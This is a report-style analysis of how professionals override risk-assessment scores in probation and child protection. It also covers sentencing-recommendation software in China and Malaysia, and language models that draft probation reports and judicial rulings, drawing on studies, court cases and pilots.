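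Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, compared formulas with human judges, including social workers and parole boards, across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formula predicted clearly better in 64 studies, the people did in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the people had all the information the formula used, and more.

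One of the earliest comparisons of professional judgement with a score covered 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. In 1928 a sociologist published a tally of 21 facts about each of them, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they gave no prediction for many cases.

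These studies compare people's judgments with a formula's. Someone who overrides a tool starts from its score and changes it only in selected cases, which might work better than judging every case from scratch. Studies of actual overrides are needed to find out.

### Overrides in Canada

One of the largest early studies, *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012), looked at adults in Ontario assessed with the LS/CMI, the successor to the LSI-R. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) examined the same tool in Quebec. The table shows their results alongside those for young people in Quebec and for the US federal system.

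| Study | People assessed | Share overridden | Direction | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues, Ontario | 26,150 adults | 15%, or 35% for people convicted of sexual offences | Raised in 14.9% of all cases, lowered in 1.6% | Worse for all measures of reoffending |
| Guay and Parent, Quebec | 3,646 adults | 6.5% | 93 raised, 144 lowered | Worse for the people overridden |
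| Parent and colleagues, Quebec | 597 young people | About a third | 181 raised, 19 lowered | No significant change |
| Cohen and colleagues, US federal system | 259,571 people | 10.6% | About 99% raised | Worse for the people overridden |

Overrides did not significantly improve prediction in any of the four studies. Guay and Parent's result is the most informative, because the Quebec officers stayed well under the 10% limit and lowered levels more often than they raised them. Among the young people, the changed levels predicted slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The YLS/CMI predicted poorly in that group, so there was little accuracy for overrides to reduce.

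Officers in Ontario raised risk levels most often for people convicted of sexual offences, perhaps because they doubted a general tool could assess this group. But the LS/CMI predicted their new sexual offences with an AUC of 0.74, and any new offence with an AUC of 0.77. Overrides reduced its accuracy particularly for this group, by raising the levels too far. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) examined Ontario records on 40,539 people and again found that prediction was weaker with overrides.

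Overrides also seem to reduce the accuracy of tools made for sexual offences. Minnesota's prisons use such a tool, and staff are allowed to override it. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* summarises a study that followed 650 people for four years after their release in 2012. The study found that overrides made the tool less accurate.

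Professionals also disagree about when to override a score. Parent and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians and researchers separately assessed 92 people convicted of sexual offences with the Static-99. The two groups gave similar answers on every other item, but their agreement on whether to override the result was very poor (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

### How raising levels lowers accuracy

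In an invented example of 100 people, officers move 20 from low to high risk for reasons unrelated to reoffending. These 20 therefore reoffend at the usual rate for people rated low, so two of them reoffend.

| Level | Tool: people | Tool: reoffended | After overrides: people | After overrides: reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 5 (10%) | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| Medium | 30 | 9 (30%) | 30 | 9 (30%) |
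| High | 20 | 10 (50%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |

After the overrides, people rated high reoffend no more often than people rated medium. The AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.62.

Better judgment about who will reoffend would not necessarily help. Even if the 20 people included all five of the low group who go on to reoffend, the AUC would still be 0.72, no better than before, because the officers would also have placed 15 people who do not reoffend above everyone rated medium. If they had moved the same 20 people up only one level, to medium, the AUC would have risen to 0.76. Officers who raise a rating therefore have to judge correctly both whether a person's risk exceeds the score and by how much.

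The federal results look much like the example. Cohen and colleagues counted new arrests within two years among the 27,480 people whose levels officers had changed.

| Level | People at this level by PCRA score | People at this level after override | New arrests, by PCRA score | New arrests, after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,766 | 175 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 9,452 | 5,503 | 18.7% | 7.5% |
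| Moderate | 5,229 | 4,801 | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 33 | 17,001 | 18.2% | 16.9% |

Among people whose risk level was overridden, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Overrides for sexual offences lowered it most, because officers moved 93% of these people straight to the highest level. That left almost no ranking among them, and the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51, close to chance. When officers acted on their own judgment, they usually raised the level by one step, and the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

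Closer supervision may have prevented crimes, in which case an officer who was right to raise a level would look wrong afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rate of new arrests was 15% under both sets of levels. Their reply doesn't answer the objection, because both sets describe the same people and so must have the same overall rate.

The size of the gap is a better answer to the objection that supervision explains it. The study's regression implies that about 40% of the people in its comparison group whom the PCRA rated high had a new arrest, compared with 17% of those rated high after an override. Supervision would have had to prevent more than half of the override group's expected arrests to explain the difference. It may have prevented some, so overrides may have been a little more accurate than the figures suggest.

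### Reasons for raising a level

Officers' most common reason for an override outside the listed grounds was drug or alcohol abuse, at 25%, which the PCRA already counts. More than half of the reasons concerned things included in the score, such as criminal history, work or friends, so the officers were counting the same facts twice. Their supervisors had to approve these overrides too, but this requirement evidently did not stop the double-counting.

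Some overrides had little to do with prediction. Federal officers raised a person's level because the person wore an electronic tag or owed a fine, either of which made more work for the officer. A senior manager in Quebec told Parent and colleagues that youth workers used overrides to adjust how intensively they worked with a young person. Frechette and Lussier, who studied 15,744 adults in the province, attribute overrides to a perceived mismatch between a person's predicted risk and how staff need to manage the case.

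An officer may have good reasons to see someone more often than the score suggests. For example, one possible sexual assault can justify more caution than several likely thefts. But a judge who reads "high risk" in a report will take it to mean that the person is likely to reoffend. The report would be clearer if the officer left the risk level unchanged and explained separately why the person needs closer supervision.

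Overrides may also bring in biases that the score was meant to keep out. In Quebec, youth workers were more likely to raise the risk level of Black young people than of white young people who started at the same level, and more likely to lower it for white young people. The associations were small, but these assessments usually come before sentencing, so a raised level could contribute to a harsher sentence.

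### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a score from one to 20, based on county records, for the risk that the child will be removed from home or that someone will call about the child again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the software labels an investigation mandatory, but a call worker can still decline one with a supervisor's approval.

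The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zero for some of the facts used to calculate the score. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. This gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) a rare chance to see what professionals do with wrong scores, since nobody could ethically show them on purpose. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions in thousands of calls up to the end of 2017.

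Call workers ordered an investigation in 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but in only 57% of those given the label by mistake. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they ordered one in almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and in about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have had the label whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Except at the top of the scale, they were worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low.

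They did not simply ignore the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of cases with a true removal score of 18 or more, up from 58%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%.

Social workers' later decisions suggest that the overrides were sensible. Among investigations with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county offered services to the family in more than half of those where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But an offer of services is another professional's judgment and does not show whether a child came to harm.

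De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judged the decisions by how closely they matched the corrected score, so their study is evidence that call workers could make up for missing data, not that they were better than a working tool. This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' finding that officers' overrides made a properly working score worse.

### What call workers could see

Allegheny's call workers could open a family's file in the county's records and find a history that the score had treated as blank. Much like a broken leg, such a history is a clear fact, missing from the formula, that anyone can check. The workers had also heard the call, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to notice when it is wrong.

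Dutch probation officers had less chance of catching the error in OxRec, because nothing in a person's file contradicted the result. The few bail judges who outperformed the algorithm also seemed to use relevant information that it lacked.

The county's limited capacity probably helped too. The agency investigates about as many cases as it has staff for, so sending a social worker to one family usually means not sending one to another, and call workers have to compare cases. Federal officers could move someone to the highest level without moving anyone else down, and they are more likely to be blamed for a crime by someone rated low than for a needless appointment.

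Policy also caused much of the federal problem. Nearly half of the overrides used the listed ground for sexual offences, whatever the officer thought of the individual. Research later showed that the PCRA worked for people with sexual offences, and that many of them had fewer new arrests than other people under supervision. After that, the federal system told officers to finish a thorough background investigation before assigning a level.

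### Changing the answers instead

Cohen and colleagues advise against forbidding overrides in response to these findings, partly because officers might then manipulate the scores. For example, a federal officer might want closer supervision for a man with five points, the highest score in the low-risk category. An official override needs a written justification and a supervisor's approval. But if the officer marks one doubtful answer against him, the man gets a sixth point and moves up a level, and the officer doesn't have to explain why.

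Kelly Hannah-Moffat, Paula Maurutto and Sarah Turnbull found this kind of adjustment when they interviewed Canadian probation staff for *Negotiated Risk* (2009). The tools were meant to limit officers' discretion, but officers were now exercising some of it when they scored cases. Staff also objected that standard assessments reduced the role of their expertise, a complaint that MHS's *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* acknowledges. MHS publishes the Level of Service tools and so has an interest in people following the scores, but the independent research supports its warning that overrides make predictions less accurate.

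Adjusted answers are worse than open overrides in that they leave no record. A judge who reads the report sees an ordinary score, and researchers cannot separate the tool's prediction from the officer's opinion. A probation service could look for the practice by checking whether unusually many people score just above a cut-off.

A low override rate is therefore hard to interpret. Catalonia's prisons have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to estimate several risks, including violent reoffending, and its results inform decisions about leave and parole. Staff may change the result, but the newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they had done so in only 3.2% of cases, which is close to the strictest suggested limit for overrides. This could mean that staff save overrides for cases where the tool misses a decisive fact, that they rarely question the result, or that they settle their doubts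 while answering the tool's questions.

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), by Manuel Portela, Carlos Castillo and colleagues, reports an experiment with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Members of the public, students and professionals, including RisCanvi users, predicted who would return to prison within two years, and they were more accurate with the algorithm's help. The professionals did not want a fully automatic system, but thought the algorithm useful for training and for checking their own predictions in difficult cases.

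## China and Malaysia: software that recommends the sentence

Some courts in China and Malaysia use software that recommends the sentence itself. The software predicts what a court would usually impose on the same facts, not the chance of reoffending. Researchers tested officers' overrides of risk scores by checking who later reoffended, but nobody can test a judge's departure from a recommended sentence this way, because no later event shows whether the judge was right.

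### How past cases become a recommendation

The software first needs the facts of the case in a form it can compare with other cases. In some Chinese courts the judge picks them from a list, which for drunk driving includes the driver's blood alcohol level and the amount of damage. Other Chinese systems extract the facts from the case file automatically. In Malaysia the judge or magistrate enters them.

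The program then looks for past cases with similar facts. In an invented example, a database holds 400 drunk-driving cases, and 60 of them involve about the same blood alcohol level and no injuries. Eight of those 60 drivers also turned themselves in. One got one month in detention, six got two months and one got three, so the software recommends two months, or a range of one to three.

Matching on more facts makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. If the driver was taking a sick child to hospital, there may be no match, and the software must either ignore that fact or recommend nothing. To avoid this problem, a program can use all 400 cases to estimate how much each fact usually adds to a sentence, much as a risk score assigns points. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, discuss two such methods that the Malaysian software might use. Linear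 regression could predict the length of a sentence, and logistic regression could predict the choice between two outcomes, such as a fine and prison.

The software shows the judge a single figure, a range or the matching cases. A judge who can read the earlier judgments may learn why a court was lenient, which an average cannot show.

### Sentencing software in Chinese courts

The District People's Court in Zichuan, Shandong province, introduced sentencing software in 2006, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025). Several local courts have since developed their own.

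One of the best known is the 206 System, which the Shanghai High People's Court built with the technology company iFlyTek. More than 400 officials from the courts, prosecutors' offices and police advised about 300 of the company's staff on the legal standards. The project began with evidence, and the software checks that each case file contains every required piece. To recommend sentences, it learns from three figures in past cases: the punishment the statute allows, the benchmark punishment (the starting figure before adjustments for circumstances such as a confession), and the punishment the court finally declared. Courts in Anhui, Guizhou and several other provinces have adopted similar iFlyTek systems.

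Other tools leave more of the work to the judge. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, has a system that suggests similar past decisions. The High People's Court of Inner Mongolia uses a program called Faxin Zhitui, which produces a report of similar cases, relevant laws and other cases involving the same parties.

Since 2024, courts have also begun to use large language models. The Shenzhen Intermediate Court launched an AI-assisted trial system that year, based on the Supreme People's Court's model. The Supreme People's Court also runs a national platform with 320 million judgments, legal opinions and other items, though the Institute could not establish whether every court will get it. A language model can process a whole file, so it might pick up details that a list of factors leaves out, such as the sick child. But the judge may find it harder to tell which past cases influenced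 the answer, or whether the model got a fact wrong.

The Institute's reported results for these systems mostly concern speed. In Hainan, software that extracts facts and helps draft judgments cut the time needed to produce them by more than half. The Institute gives no comparable figure for variation in sentences, although consistency is one of the 206 System's aims. Measuring that variation would mean comparing the spread of sentences in similar cases before and after a court adopted the software. A smaller spread would not be enough to show an improvement, because sentences also become more uniform when judges stop making exceptions they should have made.

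### Warnings about unusual sentences

The Jiangsu High People's Court has a platform that recommends similar cases, assists with sentencing and warns of "sentence deviation". It automatically takes material from the case file, predicts a sentence and compares it with the actual one. If the difference, as a ratio, is above a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning.

A fixed percentage threshold can flag a one-month difference in a short sentence and miss a two-year difference in a long one. Suppose a judge gets a warning when the sentence differs from the software's prediction by more than 30% of that prediction. A judge who gives a drunk driver three months when the software predicted two gets a warning, because the difference is 50%. A judge who gives a robber 12 years when the software predicted ten does not, because the difference is 20%.

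Warnings may catch a typing error or a suspiciously light sentence obtained with a bribe. But they flag unusual sentences, which are not always wrong. A judge who follows a bad recommendation gets no warning, so the platform checks judges' departures from the recommendations much more closely than the software's mistakes.

### Reference only, but under supervision

China's main national guidance is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Article 5 forbids AI to make decisions in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI results are for "supplemental references only", responsibility stays with the person who decides, and users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. A recommended sentence is therefore advisory on this report's scale of binding force.

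The same opinion encourages courts to develop deviation warnings, which Article 10 lists under judicial management, next to tools for finding irregularities and preventing corruption. A judge who declines the recommendation may still have the sentence compared with it, because the Jiangsu platform collects the file and calculates the deviation automatically. If the warning also reaches a supervisor, the judge may have to explain the sentence, which makes the recommendation close to one that judges must give reasons for rejecting.

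The pressure a warning puts on a judge depends on what follows it, and neither the 2022 opinion nor the Institute's description of Jiangsu makes warnings part of a judge's appraisal. But Chinese courts have long evaluated judges partly by how often higher courts change their judgments, and since 2015 the Supreme People's Court has held judges responsible for life for the quality of the cases they decide. In 2017 it adopted provisional rules for its own judges that required any of them planning to depart from the court's practice in similar cases to take the question to a meeting of judges and then to the court's judicial committee. A trial judge who gets a warning under such a system may well find it easier to change the sentence than to defend it.

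American federal judges explain such departures in open court, and the defendant can appeal. In a Chinese court, the defendant may never see the explanation a judge gives to a supervisor, and then cannot argue that the judge's first figure was better.

In China, prosecutors as well as judges use Xiao Baogong, a program that suggests penalties based on earlier judgments. Under Article 201 of the Criminal Procedure Law, a court must generally accept the sentence that prosecutors recommend for a defendant who has admitted guilt and accepted punishment, with exceptions such as a clearly inappropriate recommendation. If a prosecutor recommends the program's suggested penalty in such a case, the judge normally has to follow it, even though the prosecutor was free to ignore it.

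In *Automating Fairness?* (2021), Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues described how Chinese courts used AI to monitor judges and standardise their decisions. They warned that the data were incomplete, that courts often had not tested the algorithms, and that the technology could weaken judges' authority. In October 2026, Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, listed over-reliance, fading skills and "hidden institutional delegation" among the risks when judges work with AI (Supreme Court of Singapore, *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment*, 2026). He considered the case for AI strongest when it gathers information and weaker when it proposes an outcome. By that standard, software that lists similar judgments is safer than software that recommends a sentence.

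### Malaysia's sentencing tool

Malaysia's courts have been more open about individual cases than China's, so it is easier to see how judges there respond to the software. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the Sarawak state government, developed it with the judiciary for Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on the island of Borneo. Magistrates in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, first used it to pass sentence in February 2020, when it covered drug possession and rape.

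The Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak told GovInsider, in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, that judges needed at least an hour to read the relevant case files, while the program takes a few minutes. The program was trained on the two states' judgments from 2014 to 2019. For drug possession, its inputs include the weight of the drug and the defendant's age and employment.

The developers removed race from the algorithm to reduce bias, but other information could still act as a proxy for race, as critics feared with the Dutch neighbourhood score. The version for Peninsular Malaysia, the western part of the country, uses nationality, occupation and marital status, along with age, criminal record and the quantity of drugs, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026).

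In 2020 the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, called the five-year dataset "somewhat limited". Chandran's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reports that the institute also found judges had followed the recommendation in only a third of the cases it examined. Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating circumstances, and others gave heavier ones because they thought the recommended sentence was too weak a deterrent.

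Dutch probation officers agreed with OxRec far more often, but it is much easier to agree with a tool when choosing between three categories than when choosing a number of months. A magistrate who gives nine months when the software recommends ten has departed from its recommendation.

### The challenge in Kota Kinabalu

On the first day, the lawyer Hamid Ismail represented two men who pleaded guilty to possessing methamphetamine. Christopher Divingson Mainol, aged 26, had 0.16 grams. The software recommended nine months, and Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun imposed that sentence. Denis Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven, had 0.01 grams. The software recommended ten months, and Kakayun imposed 12.

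The man with a sixteenth of the drugs therefore got the higher recommendation. This may be because he was already serving eight months for drug use, but it is unclear whether the Sabah software took that into account. The Star's *Justice backed by AI* (2022) reported two years later that lawyers could not use the software themselves, so Ismail could not test this by changing one fact and comparing the results.

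Ismail objected before the sentencing, arguing that the court should consider only the material before it and that the software had no basis in law. He relied on Article 5(1) of Malaysia's constitution, which forbids depriving anyone of life or liberty except in accordance with law, and Article 8(1), which guarantees equality before the law. He accepted that the magistrate could ignore the recommendation but told the court, "I am afraid it might influence the decision", according to Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020). He feared anchoring, as in the German experiments with dice.

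Kakayun replied that the software would help her decide, and went ahead. The reasons for the 12-month sentence included the large number of drug cases in the area and the need to send a message to other offenders. Ismail had asked for less than five months. On appeal, the High Court reduced the sentence to six months, but it gave no reasons and did not rule on the constitutional objection (Daud, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System*).

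The six months are much closer to Ismail's figure than to the software's. This is consistent with the recommendation having raised the sentence, but Kakayun's own reasons would also explain a severe sentence, and we cannot tell the two explanations apart from one case.

The court had read the recommendation to Modili before accepting his guilty plea a second time. David Wong, then the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, considered this an improvement because defendants could now make an informed choice. This would benefit them if the recommendation were reliable, but Modili kept to his plea after hearing a recommendation of ten months and was sentenced to 12.

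The software attached a figure of 54.31% to the ten months. Daud describes it as a calculated probability, but it could mean at least two things. Simon Siah, a lawyer in Sarawak, told The Star that the system shows whether earlier cases lean towards prison or a fine, so the figure may be the estimated chance of prison. In that case, the estimated chance of a fine was nearly half, and the figure gave only weak support for imprisoning Modili. It could also be the chance of a term of about ten months, in which case prison may have been almost certain and only the length in doubt. A magistrate should treat the recommendation very differently depending on which is meant.

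Harmindar Singh Dhaliwal, a former judge of Malaysia's highest court who chairs the country's Criminal Law Review Committee, has used the case to argue that courts should test AI for bias, reliability and transparency before they adopt it (The Sun, *AI must remain assistive tool not decision maker says former judge*, 2025).

### Later rulings and current use

From July 2021, courts in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam, in peninsular Malaysia, tested a version that covered 20 common offences, including theft, assault and traffic crimes. In a Kuala Lumpur case of causing hurt that year, it recommended a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit, and the magistrate imposed 1,800.

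Sukerdi bin Damit was sentenced to ten months for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, as the software had recommended. He appealed in 2025, partly on the ground that the recommendation was excessive. The High Court in Sandakan, Sabah, upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the proper principles and considered everything relevant. As in Loomis, the court examined only the reasons given for the sentence.

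The trial on the peninsula reportedly ended in April 2022. In June 2025 the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025), which announced a study of Malaysian judges' and magistrates' views, described the tools as gradually spreading there. But in December 2025 the chief justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, told reporters that the judiciary was still only exploring them for the peninsula (Malay Mail, 2025). He confirmed that lower courts in Sabah and Sarawak were using the software and were not bound by it. In October 2026 he announced a practice direction on lawyers' and court officers' use of AI, and said judges already had their own guide (Malaysiakini, *司法机关将发AI新实务指示，规范律师法庭官员使用*, 2026).

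### When past sentences become the norm

Software that learns from past sentences reproduces them, including the ones that were too harsh. A sentencing commission can decide that courts have been punishing an offence too severely and lower the range. An average of past cases doesn't include that correction, yet a judge may read it as an official view of the right sentence. "The AI acts like a senior judge," Ismail told Chandran, and he expected young magistrates to accept its recommendations without question.

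The danger is greater if the sentences judges give now are added to the software's data. Suppose courts used to give ten months for an offence, and judges now think six months is right on average, with views ranging from four to eight. The software recommends ten, and each judge moves halfway towards it. A judge who would have given four months gives seven, and one who would have given eight gives nine. The difference between them shrinks from four months to two, which looks like a success for consistency, but the average sentence is eight months, two more than the judges think right.

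If nobody updates the database, the average stays at eight months. If the software uses only the previous year's sentences, it recommends eight months, and the average falls to seven, then to six and a half the following year. The fall is slower if the old cases stay in the data. Updating changes the recommendation only if some judges depart from it. If every judge follows it exactly, the new cases repeat the old ones and the sentence stays at ten months.

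This is an argument against strict deviation warnings, since they discourage the departures that would move the average. Siah wanted the Malaysian data updated more often, and it is not clear how much the software has learned since 2019. It recommended ten months for Sukerdi in 2025, the same as for Modili in 2020, even though the High Court had cut Modili's sentence to six. Two cases are too few to show that the recommendations have not changed. If the database records the magistrate's 12 months for Modili instead of the High Court's six, the software learns from a sentence that a higher court has corrected.

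Past sentences become a poorer guide when the law changes. Until Malaysia abolished the mandatory death penalty in 2023, judges had to impose it for murder, with a few exceptions. Software trained on those judgments would have recommended death in nearly every murder case, and could not have helped judges choose between death and a long prison term once the law allowed both.

Using the software in a different region can cause a similar error. The version for peninsular Malaysia based its recommendations on sentences from the courts of Sabah and Sarawak. Modili's sentence was severe partly because of the amount of drug crime in his area. If other magistrates in Sabah reasoned the same way, their sentences would have raised the recommendation for a defendant in Kuala Lumpur, where that reason might not apply.

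### Consistency as a demand of justice

The courts reply that a sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. Wong called inconsistency a worldwide complaint and asked why one person should get a year when another gets only a fine. The equality guarantee that Ismail invoked against the software also supports this argument. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances are not equal before the law if one goes to prison for a year because of the magistrate's temperament. Roger Chin, a lawyer in Sabah, told The Star that even if junior judges rely heavily on the software, that is better than relying on gut feeling or personal bias.

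Supporters can also point out that judges already learn the usual sentence from colleagues and earlier judgments. That habit can keep sentences from changing too, and it is harder to inspect than a database.

The argument for consistency is strong when cases are alike, but the software's list of facts determines which cases count as alike. Foong Cheng Leong, a member of the Malaysian Bar Council's intellectual property committee, compared someone who steals milk powder for a starving child with someone who steals a phone to sell. A program that uses only the offence, the value of the goods and the thief's age may recommend the same sentence for both. Those sentences would be consistent but unjust, because the reason for a theft affects how much blame the thief deserves.

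Foong proposed that Malaysia recognise the software in its Criminal Procedure Code and give defendants and their lawyers access to it before the hearing. A lawyer could then prepare an argument about what the recommendation leaves out. *Beyond black boxes and biases*, a 2025 article on AI and inconsistent sentences, proposes a separate tool for each sentencing factor instead of one recommendation that weighs them all. A judge could then accept the software's estimate of how much courts usually add to a sentence for a criminal record, but decide without it how much to take off for a hungry child.

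## Language models that draft reports and rulings

A draft written by a language model influences the judge through the facts it includes and the words it uses for them, even if it recommends no specific sentence. A defence lawyer can object that a recommended sentence of nine months is too long, but the judge cannot tell from a draft what it leaves out.

Suppose a man tells his probation officer that he drank heavily after his father died, stopped in March, and later missed two appointments because his employer changed his shifts. One summary might read, "He has a history of alcohol misuse and has missed appointments." Another might read, "He stopped drinking in March and missed two appointments because his shifts changed." Both are accurate, but the first makes him look like a worse candidate for community supervision.

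A drafted paragraph has no AUC or cut-off. A lawyer who suspected an error in OxRec could have recalculated the percentage in a few minutes, but checking a summary means going back to the notes or the recording, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save. Overrides are also hard to count, because edits may range from deleting an adjective to rewriting a page, and an officer who changes nothing may have checked every line or none.

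Officers have always chosen what to put in a report, but when they edit a language model's draft instead of writing the report themselves, they may not know what it omits.

### Missouri's report builder

In 2026 Missouri's probation and parole officers began writing sentencing assessment reports, the state's pre-sentence reports, with a tool from Recidiviz, an American nonprofit that builds software for prisons and probation services. According to *April Product Updates* (Knight, 2026), the tool takes the officer through the charges, criminal record, drug use, risk scores, employment, statements from the defendant and victim, and recommendations. It fills in some fields with data the state already holds, and the officer adds mitigating factors, the defendant's needs, and suggested strategies for supervision or prison.

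Knight doesn't mention AI-generated text in these reports. The same announcement promotes Wanda, an AI chatbot that interviews prisoners on a tablet and writes a summary for their case managers, so Recidiviz would presumably have advertised AI drafting in the sentencing reports too if the tool had it. Missouri's tool therefore appears to be a structured form that officers fill in themselves. That could change, because Recidiviz lists drafting reports among the general uses of its AI, though agencies can decline it.

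According to Recidiviz's *Presentence Investigation*, the company's standard product for these reports collects data and also charts what happened to past defendants of the same gender, with similar risk scores and offences, who received different sentences. Each state gets its own version, so Missouri's judges may not see these charts.

Judges could easily misread reoffending rates. As in the Tulane study of Virginia, the rate might be higher after prison only because judges had imprisoned the more dangerous people.

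The product also lists local alternatives to prison, such as drug courts, mental health treatment and restorative justice. This is probably its most useful feature for a judge, because a busy officer may not know every programme in the area. It would only partly address the complaint of Virginia's judges that their areas had too few alternatives, because listing programmes does not add places on them.

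### Meeting notes in English and Welsh probation

In England and Wales, language models already process the notes on which probation officers base their reports. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the Inspectorate of Probation (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), describes the probation service's use of AI as limited and mostly administrative. The main program, Justice Transcribe, transcribes and summarises meetings. Between October 2025 and June 2026 it summarised more than 800,000 of them and reportedly halved the time spent taking notes. The service's case management system can also find notes by meaning, even if the wording differs or the officer has misspelled something.

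Used together, these tools can pass a mistake from one document to another. If a summary wrongly records that a woman admitted using drugs, an officer searching her file for drug problems a year later may find that claim and repeat it in a pre-sentence report. The judge would then read it as the officer's own finding.

Recidiviz, which offers a similar program for meetings, treats this kind of error as the most serious. According to *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026), its reviewers grade each output "good", "partial" or "bad". An output is partial if it assigns an action to the wrong person, and bad if it records that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite. At first, staff check every output within two business days, and the program may handle only 20 meetings a week. Later, they check a tenth of the outputs, plus any flagged as faulty, and the limit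 rises to 200 meetings a week. After full release, a second AI system checks every output and people check a sample.

Inagaki gives no error rates, but even a low rate would matter at the scale of Justice Transcribe. If one summary in 1,000 contained a serious mistake, 800,000 meetings would have produced 800 such summaries. The program handled about 23,500 meetings a week on average, so checking a tenth of the summaries by hand would mean reading about 2,350 a week.

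McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also question whether officers will spend the time they save with people on probation. Taking notes by hand may help an officer get to know someone, and checking a program's output takes time. Saving time in one office can create work in another. When Hertfordshire's police tried using language models to write witness statements, officers saved time, but disclosure staff and prosecutors had more work because they had to disclose every version of each statement.

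Future tools may influence sentencing decisions more directly. In 2025, a government-commissioned review of sentencing proposed using AI to help determine who is suitable for a community sentence. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues recommend a published checklist that the probation service must complete before adopting any AI tool and keep using afterwards, so that it can withdraw a tool that causes harm.

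### Draft rulings in Los Angeles

Learned Hand, an American company founded in 2024, sells software that summarises the papers in a case, writes research memos and drafts tentative rulings for judges, using samples of a judge's writing to match the style. The software runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave it to half a dozen civil judges in a pilot that costs about $314,000 and lasts into early 2027.

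The company's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, told the Los Angeles Times that courts in ten states use the software (*AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*). Michigan's Supreme Court has used it since 2025 to review requests for permission to appeal, including in criminal cases.

The Los Angeles contract also provides for tests in criminal cases. According to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, the contract covers motions to exclude evidence and requests by convicted people to reopen their cases. Two judges recalled a presentation in which senior colleagues suggested using the software on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The court and the company denied planning to do so, though the court confirmed that the contract would allow it.

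Klapper defends the software mainly as a way to reduce delay. When he was a law clerk, some cases sat on his desk for nearly a year because he did not have five free hours to read the papers. A convicted person who asks a court to correct a sentence might finish serving it while waiting. The court's spokesman added that clerks and research attorneys have always written drafts for judges.

Unlike a clerk, the same software may draft for every judge in a court, so if it tends to play down evidence of childhood abuse, it may harm all the court's defendants rather than just those before one judge.

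The district attorney, Nathan Hochman, objected that a tentative ruling, even one written by a human clerk, sways a judge who has not yet formed a view. A judge outside the pilot told the Los Angeles Times that the draft becomes "your reference point" even if the judge rejects it. The effect they describe resembles anchoring, but a draft also includes reasons, which may make it harder to set aside than a number alone.

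The court has two main safeguards. Judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it, and the software checks every sentence against its sources, with links that the judge can follow. The source check should catch invented precedents, which have embarrassed many lawyers and some judges. It cannot catch an argument that the draft leaves out, because it checks only what the draft contains.

The editing rule also means that the losing side may not know there was an AI draft to object to. CalMatters reports that the court's policy requires disclosure only for documents written entirely by AI, so a judge who edits an AI draft never has to disclose its use.

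Outsiders also have little evidence for judging the software. Learned Hand tests it for bias and accuracy but had not published the results when CalMatters reported on it. Most courts and probation offices lack the expertise to test such products themselves, so Wroblewski proposes an independent public body to do it.

### Models as judges

In several experiments, researchers asked language models to decide whole cases. For *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court had broadcast the trial online. They gave the resulting 177,100 versions to 16 models. Changing a fact changed the model's answer more than 15% of the time on average.

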